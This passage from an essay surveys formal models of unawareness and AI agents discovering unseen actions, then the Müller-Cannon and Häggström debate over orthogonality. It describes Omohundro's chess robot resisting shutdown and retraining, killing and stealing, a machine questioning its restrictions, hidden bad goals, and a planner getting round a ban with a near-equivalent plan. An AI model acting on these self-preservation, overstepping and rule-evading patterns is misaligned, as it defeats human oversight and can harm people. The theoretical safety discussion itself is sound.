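1. **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
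2. **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. You never know that you are unaware of some specific thing.
3. **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

They illustrate the idea with a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations rule out the driveway he wants. It would be absurd to say that he *knows* he doesn't know this, because someone who says "I don't know whether the rules allow my driveway" has already thought of the problem.

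The standard model adds an assumption called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. It means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either the window opens or it doesn't". The four assumptions together imply that the agent is never unaware of anything:

- U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
- UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
- ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω), because KU(E) is empty and so ¬KU(E) contains every state.
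- ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(E) = ∅, whatever E is.

Suppose the woman is unaware of the window. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of it. But in every state, she doesn't know that she is unaware of the window, so by necessitation she knows that she doesn't know this, which is a contradiction. In the model, she knows a trivial truth about the window, but she could hardly know it without having the window in mind.

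Some economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting agents miss obvious inferences. Dekel and colleagues test this with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. One night both animals are quiet. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion. Watson doesn't know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But in this model, he is unaware of a human intruder only on quiet nights, and he is aware of quiet nights as a possibility. He is therefore aware of his own unawareness of an intruder, which breaks the third condition.

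Dropping necessitation doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a second theorem, Dekel and colleagues assume only that an agent who is aware of something knows the trivial truths about it, such as "if the window is open, it is open". It follows that an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Not everyone accepts that these results rule out the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that one can't use necessitation to refute the model, because genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, and proposes a revised version of the model. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the standard model may be inadequate for one but that there is no reason to think it fails for the other two. These objections concern which assumptions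 a model of unawareness needs, and the derivation still shows that the four assumptions can't all hold if an agent is unaware of something.

### Models that make room

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several sets that describe the world in more or less detail. Suppose only two facts matter, whether the door is locked and whether the window opens. The most detailed set has four states, one for each combination. A less detailed set has two states, which describe only the door. The woman is in one of the four detailed states, but the states she considers possible all come from the less detailed set. Because those states leave out the window, the statement "the window opens" is neither true nor false in them.

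The negation of an event therefore no longer covers every state outside it. "The window doesn't open" covers only the states that describe the window as staying shut. In the third line of the derivation, ¬KU(E) now contains only the states that can describe E, and the agent knows this trivial event only if it is aware of E. The derivation then ends with U(E) instead of the empty set, so it shows only that an agent who is unaware of E is unaware of E. The agent can be unaware of something even though all three conditions hold.

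The model can also represent two people with different blind spots. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the value of each share by $20, and a potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of what the other has thought of. At a price of $100, the owner thinks he is selling something worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth $100 or $120, so both may be happy to trade.

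Under KU introspection, the woman can't know she is unaware *of the window*, but she could still know she is unaware of *something*, as Dekel and colleagues point out. More often, people are unsure whether they have missed anything. According to Schipper, an early logic of awareness couldn't describe this uncertainty. Halpern and Rêgo fixed this problem in 2013.

Economists have also asked how such a person should choose. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome called "none of the above" to the ones the person can describe. In their example, a patient can take either of two medicines. Each may succeed, fail or have some long-term effect that nobody has imagined, which gives nine possible combinations. The patient can fully describe only four of them, but she can still give the other five a probability. She can also give the unknown outcome a value, low if the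 unknown frightens her and high if it excites her.

A discovery may make an agent feel that less remains to be found, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth. It may also make her feel that more remains, as Karni and Vierø think the discovery of the structure of DNA did. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the approach to decisions over many periods.

The patient is missing an outcome of a known action, while the woman in the room is missing an action that leads to a known outcome. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work. Their earlier paper, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), covers new actions only after someone has discovered them. One of its examples is option trading, which was invented long after people knew what it was to gain or lose money.

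In that paper, discovering a new possibility leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If rain was twice as likely as sunshine before, it still is. Li gives an example that casts doubt on this rule. An urn contains red, black and white balls, but Alex is colour-blind and can't tell red from black, so he has never thought of red balls. He might reasonably think a black ball twice as likely as a white one. Once he learns about the red balls, he may decide that all three colours are equally likely, so black is no longer twice as likely as white.

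### A decision process with an "explore" action

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) calculates the chance that an agent will find what it is missing, which none of the models above does. It modifies a standard tool of AI research, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the agent is always in one of several states. The action it picks determines the chance of moving to each other state and the reward for doing so. The agent may have to learn what its actions do, but it normally starts with a complete list of them, as AIXI does.

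In the new version, the agent starts with only part of the list. It can perform only the actions it is aware of and a special action called *explore*. Exploring leaves the agent in the same state but may add a new action to its list. It can also carry a penalty. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, and a player who thinks without finding a new move has lost time.

Halpern and colleagues distinguish all the actions an agent could try from the few that are useful. Someone playing a video game for the first time could press any combination of keys, move the mouse or even move her eyes in front of a webcam, but most of these actions have no effect on the game.

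The agent has to suspect that it is missing something. If it doesn't, Halpern and colleagues say, one can leave the missing actions out of the problem.

Success depends on the discovery probability, D(j, t). This is the chance that the agent's t-th attempt at exploring reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered and the previous t − 1 attempts found nothing. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, since having more actions to find should make it easier to find one. How D changes with t depends on the kind of search:

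- If you are feeling for the power button on a new phone, D rises, because you have less and less of the surface left to check.
- If you test possible actions at random, D stays the same.
- If you are looking for a proof, D falls. Halpern and colleagues say that a long search makes you doubt that there is a proof.

Their reason for the fall isn't quite right, because D already assumes that something is left to find. A better reason is that people try their most promising ideas first. If a hundred attempts haven't produced the proof, it is probably the kind you are bad at finding.

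### A search that may never succeed

In their main example, there is only one state. The agent knows one action, which pays r₁ each time. It also knows that there is exactly one other action and that this pays a larger amount, r₂. It just doesn't know what the action is. A mathematician might be in this position if she knew that a proof existed and would make her famous. The discovery probability is:

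D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)²

So the first attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of success, the second 1 in 9 and the third 1 in 16. The chance that all of the first t attempts fail is:

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²)

Each factor has the form 1 − 1/n², which equals (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n. The product is therefore:

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × … × (t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1))

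Here 3/2 cancels with 2/3, 4/3 cancels with 3/4, and so on. Only the first and last terms are left:

P(no discovery in t attempts) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The probability that the agent has not found the better action is always more than one half. After a million attempts, it is still 50.00005%. No method of deciding when to explore can avoid this, so the agent's expected reward is never more than halfway between r₁ and r₂. If the known action has a reward of 1 and the hidden one has a reward of 9, the agent can expect at most 5. The agent knows that the better action exists and what its reward is, but this doesn't help the agent find it.

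### When exploring works, and how fast

Halpern and colleagues prove that, if no single attempt is certain to succeed, whether an agent can find its missing options depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities over all attempts, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ….

- If the sum is finite, no method can guarantee nearly the best possible reward in every situation that fits what the agent knows.
- If the sum is infinite, there is a method that comes as close to the best reward as one likes, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

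The reason is that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). The chance that every attempt fails is a product of terms 1 − D, so it is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the Ds. This chance shrinks towards zero if S grows without limit, but stays above some positive value if S levels off. In the example above, S never gets past about 0.64.

The difference between schedules shows up quickly:

| Chance of success on attempt t | Still nothing after 9 attempts | After 44 | After 99 |
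|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 51% | 50.5% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 10% | 2.2% | 1% |
| 0.1 every time | 39% | 0.97% | 0.003% |

An agent with a constant 10% chance of success per attempt starts out the least likely of the three to succeed. Its cumulative chance of success doesn't overtake that of the 1/(t + 1)² searcher until the sixth attempt, or that of the 1/(t + 1) searcher until the 34th. An agent's early chance of success is therefore a poor guide to whether it will eventually succeed.

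How quickly the agent can learn depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

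To cut the chance of failure to one in a million, the searcher with a constant 10% chance of success per attempt needs 132 attempts, while the searcher whose chance on attempt t is 1/(t + 1) needs 999,999. If the sum of the chances grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of attempts, the chance of failure after T attempts is roughly 1/ln T, and cutting it even to 1% would take about 10⁴³ attempts.

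URMAX, the method that achieves these results, extends an earlier one in which the agent assumes every action is as rewarding as possible until it has tried that action often enough to judge it, so the agent either does well or learns something. URMAX also has the agent explore in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With one state, a 4% accepted chance of failure and a constant D of 0.1, the agent would explore 47 times.

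The agent doesn't need to know how many actions it is missing, because URMAX starts with low guesses for the number of states, the number of actions and the largest reward, and keeps raising them. But if the sum is finite, the agent can fail even when it knows all three values.

These results assume that more hidden actions never make discovery harder. Halpern and colleagues consider a case where this assumption fails, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). An agent with 900 hidden actions would then have a 90% chance of finding none of them in 100 attempts, so an agent that has failed 100 times might still be missing 900 actions. If it knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can work out how long to explore. Otherwise it can never be confident that it has explored for long enough.

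The agent does need to know D, and it is hard to see how it would. If it overestimates its chances of discovery, it will stop exploring too soon. It also can't tell from its past attempts whether the sum is infinite, because that depends on attempts it hasn't made yet.

Even when the sum is infinite, the search can be hopelessly long. A constant one-in-a-billion chance per attempt gives an infinite sum, but the agent needs about 4.6 billion attempts for a 99% chance of success. Halpern and colleagues mention humanoid robots with more than 20 joints or other independent ways of moving. If each of 20 joints had just ten settings, there would be 10²⁰ postures to test. They say engineers must design the robot's actions themselves when discovery would take too long.

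### Learning from an expert

The woman would probably get out much sooner if someone mentioned the window. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that finds missing actions with this kind of help. It is advised by an expert who knows the whole problem and always tells the truth, but doesn't know what the learner believes. The learner may also be unaware of some features of its surroundings. For example, a robot that has never heard of rain can't notice whether it is raining.

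The expert speaks up only when the learner is doing badly enough and some time has passed since the last piece of advice. The learner can discover what it is missing in three ways:

- **Better actions:** the expert says that a different action would have been better just now. If the learner has never heard of the action, it adds it to its list.
- **Conflicting advice:** the expert recommends fetching an umbrella on one occasion and not on another, but the two occasions look identical to the robot. The robot asks what was different, and the expert says that it was raining on one of them.
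- **Unexpected rewards:** the learner gets different rewards in situations that look the same, so it asks what else affects the reward.

When the robot asks the expert what was different, it knows that it is missing something but not what. It can refer to rain only as "whatever was different", but that is enough for the expert to answer.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the gap between the learner's performance and the best possible performance eventually stays within the limit the expert tolerates, however little the learner was aware of at first. The proof assumes that every feature of the problem affects which course of action is best.

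They also tested the learner on two simulated tasks. In the smaller one, a robot has to buy coffee and take it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. It has four actions, but at first it knows only how to move, and the only feature it knows about is whether the owner has coffee. With the expert's help, the learner quickly found the actions it needed and learned the best behaviour.

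In the larger task, set in a factory, the learner had to shape, paint and connect parts. It started with four of the 14 actions and one of the 14 features, and at first treated connecting the parts as its only goal. It again learned the best behaviour. In both tasks, it learned faster when it kept what it knew after each discovery than when it started over.

When the expert in the coffee task was very tolerant, the robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. It was already doing well enough without one, so the expert saw no need to interrupt. How much the learner discovers therefore depends partly on how demanding the expert is.

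The simulated expert is never wrong, so its advice is more reliable than real advice. The learner also starts using the advice immediately, whereas the AI agents that Engländer and colleagues tested usually ignored the solution they had read about.

Advice is also limited to what somebody already knows. A prisoner may learn about a window that her jailer forgot from another prisoner who has noticed it, but she can't learn from anyone about a way out that nobody has thought of.

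### Where intelligence comes in

These models assume that an agent can't choose an action it hasn't conceived of, so they can't support that claim. Halpern and colleagues and Innes and Lascarides all allow the agent to perform only actions it is aware of. Innes and Lascarides admit in a footnote that this may not always hold, since an agent might lean on a button without realising that the button is part of the task. The models also leave out behaviour that training can strengthen without the agent conceiving of it.

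Greater intelligence might help an agent find more of the actions open to it. In the model by Halpern and colleagues, it could do so only by changing D, and they don't explain what makes D high or low. One can still use the model to compare two ways of being more intelligent.

Suppose that the agent whose chance of discovery is 1/(t + 1)² starts to think a thousand times faster. It gets through its attempts sooner, but its chance of ever finding the hidden action is still only 50%. If it instead thinks at the old speed but has twice the chance of success on every attempt, its chance of never finding the action falls from 50% to about 22%. It may still search forever without success, because the sum of the discovery probabilities is still finite. To be sure of finding the action eventually, it needs its chance of success per attempt to fall slowly enough that this sum is infinite. It might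 achieve this by switching to a new method when its ideas stop working. We can't tell from the mathematics whether more intelligent agents do this, because that depends on how they think.

The model may also underestimate a capable agent. D depends on how many actions are hidden and how long the agent has searched, but not on what it has already found, whereas in real life one discovery often leads to another. For example, a prisoner who realises that her belt buckle can turn a screw may start to notice screws she had overlooked.

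A jailer who relies on the prisoner's ignorance therefore needs to know more than how likely she is to think of the window tonight. If she has a 10% chance of thinking of it each evening, she will probably still be there tomorrow morning, but the chance that she thinks of it within 44 evenings is 99%.

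## Can a mind look beyond its task for means without also questioning its goal?

So far, the woman in the locked room has wanted to get out, and the only question has been whether she would think of the window. But if she considers more than the door, she may also ask whether she needs to leave at all, since the meeting she is missing may not matter.

The argument about AI assumes that a capable machine would look far beyond its task for ways to reach its goal but still keep that goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that one can assume both. They make their case partly with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

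### Omohundro's chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to murder him, and its goal gives it no reason not to. It would play better with more computing power, chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone tried to make it play draughts as well, it would resist, because it would end up playing less chess.

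Omohundro compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. He later reduced the argument to one sentence about a chess player that can't play once someone has turned it off. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following the argument.

Ordinary chess programs don't do any of this, because they search only chess positions, and being unplugged isn't a chess position. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project in Utrecht, argues that they never could. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search, so no amount of computing power would make it look for ways to win outside the game. Designers could give the program a wider set to search, but then nobody should be surprised by what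 it does. In the post's example, someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people can't complain when it kills its opponent.

This is a good objection to the idea that a chess program would become dangerous just by getting better at chess, but it doesn't apply to a machine built to act in the wider world. Omohundro's robot must be such a machine, since it knows about electricity, money and roboticists, and can tell that they affect its results.

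### Stepping outside the frame

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use "frame" for what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. For a chess program, the frame is the board and the rules. They point out that Omohundro's computer becomes dangerous only because it can look beyond this frame.

They consider moving between narrower and wider frames an important part of general intelligence, and quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that intelligence can "jump out of the task" and survey what it has done. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

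Müller and Cannon contrast this with instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal. They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because what matters changes during the battle. She may even decide to lose a battle to win the war.

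The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls that the same book by Hofstadter predicted that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, writing after Deep Blue had made news, says that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction. A machine can play better than any human and still be unable to think about anything except chess. But Deep Blue's success doesn't show whether a machine that *could* think about other things could also get bored with chess.

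### How a machine could tell what is relevant

The word "frame" comes from an old problem in AI, the frame problem, which began as a technical problem in logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the program can infer that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

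The programmer could add a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged. But with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this could take nearly 100,000 rules. Researchers have largely solved the technical problem by letting a program assume that nothing has changed unless it has evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers found a wider problem that this doesn't solve. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its belief about the temperature of the room. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with as many beliefs as a person can't check every one each time it moves its arm, so it needs some way to tell which are relevant and check only those. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

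Relevance also depends on the context, which the robot has to recognise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because a machine has to pick out a context's relevant features to recognise it, and needs a broader context to do that. Critics of early AI pointed out that its successes came in areas such as chess, where the designers had decided in advance what could be relevant.

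Omohundro's story assumes that the robot can overcome the frame problem. Out of all the facts about the world, the robot has to recognize that its power supply, the roboticist's intentions and the local banks are relevant to chess. Searching more chess positions would never lead it to them.

### The dilemma

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument that AI could drive humanity extinct as follows:

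1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. He claims that "more or less" any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal, which leaves room for exceptions such as the goal of being stupid.

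Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like that of humans, but much more of it, and in the second, instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument is invalid, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money. They therefore try using a single meaning in both premises.

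If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the claim that a superintelligent machine could have any goal needs a new defence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of a life. A superintelligent machine is supposed to outperform people at practically every kind of thinking, so it ought to be able to reflect on its goals and change them too.

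Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. The Go-playing program AlphaGo already has superhuman skill of this kind, but it threatens nobody because it considers only Go. It would have to start considering the rest of the world to become a threat. Stuart Russell says that a machine would realise it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine able to realise this can consider things beyond its task, which seems to let it reflect on its goals as well.

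To illustrate this, they imagine a hugely improved Go program called AlphaGo+++ and list 14 thoughts it might have. People who warn about AI seem to assume it could have four of these thoughts but not the other ten. The table paraphrases some from each group.

| Supposedly accessible to the program | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
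| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | Dominating the world may make others suffer. |
| I should kill all humans, because that would help me win. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to separate these two groups. They see no reason why a program that can work out that banks are relevant to Go would stop before working out that it is also relevant to ask whether winning matters.

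The right-hand column mixes different kinds of thought. One is that domination makes people suffer. This is partly a prediction about people, and a program whose goal was to dominate them would need such predictions to foresee how they would resist. The full list also includes the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. This would be useful to a program with any goal, because a program with inconsistent goals would undo its own work. So a capable planner would probably have several of these "inaccessible" thoughts. It is harder to say whether it would have the ones that would give it a reason to stop pursuing its goal.

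### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because all the reasoning in question serves some goal. When the Go program reasons about banks, its goal is still to win at Go.

He says that "accessible" could mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program can consider anything that people can, so every thought on the list is weakly accessible to it.

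By contrast, greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent agent can consider but won't accept, because it is false. The program may fail to accept some of the thoughts on the list for the same reason.

One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For a program that values only winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, the number of wins doesn't change, so killing all humans has zero utility and the claim is false by the program's standard.

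Müller and Cannon could object that they don't mean utility by the program's standard, an objection Häggström also considers. Suppose that "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The program can then work out that killing everyone would have negative utility, but this may not change what it does, because its goal is about Go, not pleasure or suffering.

This considerably weakens the argument from the list. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can go with almost any goals. It doesn't cover which moral claims an intelligent agent can consider or believe. A historian can accurately explain why a medieval knight thought an insult demanded a duel without wanting to fight. Similarly, a machine could write an excellent essay on why promises matter and still break a promise.

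### When would a machine change its goal?

Müller and Cannon consider four ways to deny that a generally intelligent machine would change its goals for the better. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but not do it, or reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

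Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. He thinks how often it would do so is an open question, and says the answer may depend on how people design the machine. He also agrees that the machine would act on whatever goals it had, since that is what having a goal means for a machine. But he thinks it would rarely revise its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

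His reason is that the machine needs a standard for comparing goals, and until it has changed its goal, the only standard it has is the present one. In symbols, an agent with goal G will switch to a different goal only if:

V_G(switch) > V_G(keep)

Here V_G is the value the agent expects, measured by its present goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make a billion if it keeps that goal and a thousand if it switches to preserving ecosystems. It will keep its goal, however good the case for preserving ecosystems may be.

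The same rule can lead the machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice meant partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail.

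Other writers describe less dramatic cases. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. Everitt, Lea and Hutter suggest in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because its goals may affect what other agents do. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström collect further examples in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They conclude that some goals won't last in some environments, but they don't conclude that any goal is incompatible with intelligence in every environment.

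In all these cases, the change serves the old goal. Müller and Cannon instead have in mind an agent that gives up a goal because it sees that the goal isn't worth pursuing. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't do this. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal, and its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that".

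But one could give the same reply about any change of goal. If a machine made paperclips for a thousand years and then took up gardening, we could say that its real goal had always been "paperclips, then gardening". The claim that machines keep their final goals would then be true by definition, and would not help us predict what a machine will do next. Häggström acknowledges that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

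He also thinks people are more flexible because we don't clearly know what our final goals are, or whether we have any. We therefore try out different aims until one seems to suit us, and other people can easily influence us. On this view, our flexibility comes from confusion and isn't a sign of intelligence. He thinks the human closest to the paperclip maker in steadfastness is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose.

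This explanation is plausible, but it could also support Müller and Cannon. If people can be generally intelligent without clear final goals, perhaps machines can too. Häggström's rule applies only to an agent that judges every proposed change by a definite goal, so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a machine with several vague aims that sometimes conflict. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that a superintelligent AI could become unable to act at all because of conflicts between the goals it might adopt.

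### Where moral realism would matter

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If it is right, a machine that questioned its goal might have a better standard available than the goal itself.

Häggström thinks moral realism wouldn't be enough to make the machine change its goal. It would also have to be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what is morally right, and that any such agent who knows what is right will act on it. He calls these three claims together "the Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three. He is sceptical of the combination but admits that most of his argument about goals fails if it is true.

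The part about acting on moral knowledge matters especially here, because the machine in his example accepts the facts about suffering and carries on. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility as a way to repair the standard argument, but they say that anyone who adopts it has to defend moral insight without motivation, which some philosophers reject. They also think it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. This seems wrong, because the thesis allows for a highly intelligent machine that knows its goal is bad and pursues it anyway.

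Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also holds that a superintelligent machine could have bad goals. Dung argues that people who say intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Dung adds that those who appeal to moral realism and the view that moral judgements motivate misunderstand what the second view implies.

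Müller and Cannon consider another repair, denying that any goal is better than another, which would leave the machine nothing to discover by reflecting. But they say that anyone who denies this would have to admit that human extinction is bad only by their own standards, and that they can't even discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. Häggström, who doubts moral realism himself, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

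Even if a machine did discover the moral truth and act on it, people might not be safe. Bostrom considers the case where the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent machine would then have a moral reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert the other galaxies. Müller and Cannon also accept that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

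Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always ends at the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there could be a limited number of end points, with the machine's starting goal determining which one it reaches. Designers would then have to choose a starting goal that leads to the right end point.

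### A planner that never considers its goal

AIXI-tl, the impossibly slow program that picks the best proposal from a vast number of smaller programs, looks like a counterexample to Müller and Cannon. Given any reward, it will search for ways to get it in a very wide range of environments. However intelligent it becomes, it won't decide that the reward isn't worth having.

The obvious answer is that AIXI-tl doesn't reason about its goal, so it isn't evidence that an agent could do so and still keep the goal. Müller and Cannon say that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise the reward. They think AIXI-tl has instrumental intelligence, but doubt that this is enough to make a machine dangerous.

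AIXI-tl is good evidence that an agent can, in principle, search widely for means without questioning its goal, but it provides no evidence about what an agent would do if it did question its goal.

AIXI-tl is also an imperfect example of wide search, because AIXI, the model it is based on, can't represent itself as part of its environment. AIXI therefore can't properly have the thought "I can't win if someone turns me off", which is one of the four that everyone in this debate assumes the Go program could have. This supports Müller and Cannon's suspicion that purely instrumental models leave out something a dangerous machine would need.

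### Two abilities that may or may not come together

Müller and Cannon are right that finding unexpected means takes more than choosing well from a fixed list. A machine that finds them has to notice that something outside its usual task is relevant, and the theory of rational choice applies only after an agent has done this. But their argument also requires that an agent with this ability will apply it to its own final goal, and their examples don't support that. In one, a general gives up a battle to win the war, and she changes her frame many times without asking whether the war is worth winning. In another, an adult lets a child win a game, but the adult presumably cared about the child's happiness before the game began.

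The widening also has a fairly natural stopping point. In the encyclopedia's example of the robot and the cup, what is relevant depends on the robot's job. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that it can now reach the shelf. Likewise, a program whose goal is to win at Go has a reason to think about its plug, because someone could stop it from winning by pulling the plug out. It usually has no reason to ask whether winning is important, because the answer won't help it win. So if relevance means relevance to the goal, the line between the two columns of thoughts isn't arbitrary.

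This shows that an agent could have one ability without the other, but not that the machines people build will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend only the possibility that intelligence could go with any goal, but then reason as if hostile goals were likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version of the thesis, that being very good at reasoning from ends to means doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goals. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how likely any particular goal is.

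*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the strict separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to expect an animal's values to shape its intelligence, but little reason to expect its intelligence to correct those values. For example, a fox learns its way around henhouses because it wants chickens, and learning more doesn't weaken that desire.

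Language models are a more relevant case, because they learn from human writing, which is full of both clever schemes and moral objections to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused at once and gave moral reasons. Such a system can evidently access thoughts like those in the right-hand column, at least in the weak sense. But its answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when pursuing a goal by itself, and the same paper notes that a system with bad goals might have reasons to hide them.

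If a machine learns to question its goals, the result could be good or bad. In Müller and Cannon's examples, an agent with a silly or harmful goal comes to see something better. But a machine carefully designed to respect its restrictions could also question whether it should respect them. A prisoner who has noticed the window may be staying only because she gave her word, and she may climb out if she starts to wonder whether a promise to a jailer counts.

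## Would a more capable planner find ways around rules written by less capable people?

Suppose people give a machine rules that stand in the way of its goal but don't change the goal. Yudkowsky argues that such rules tend to fail once the machine plans better than the people who wrote them. The machine may obey every rule and still do something as unwelcome as what the rules forbid.

### How a ban can fail

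Suppose an agent has thought of three plans, which it values at 10, 9.8 and 6. The people in charge want the plan worth 6 and would object to both of the others, but they have noticed only the one worth 10. They forbid that plan, so the agent carries out the one worth 9.8.

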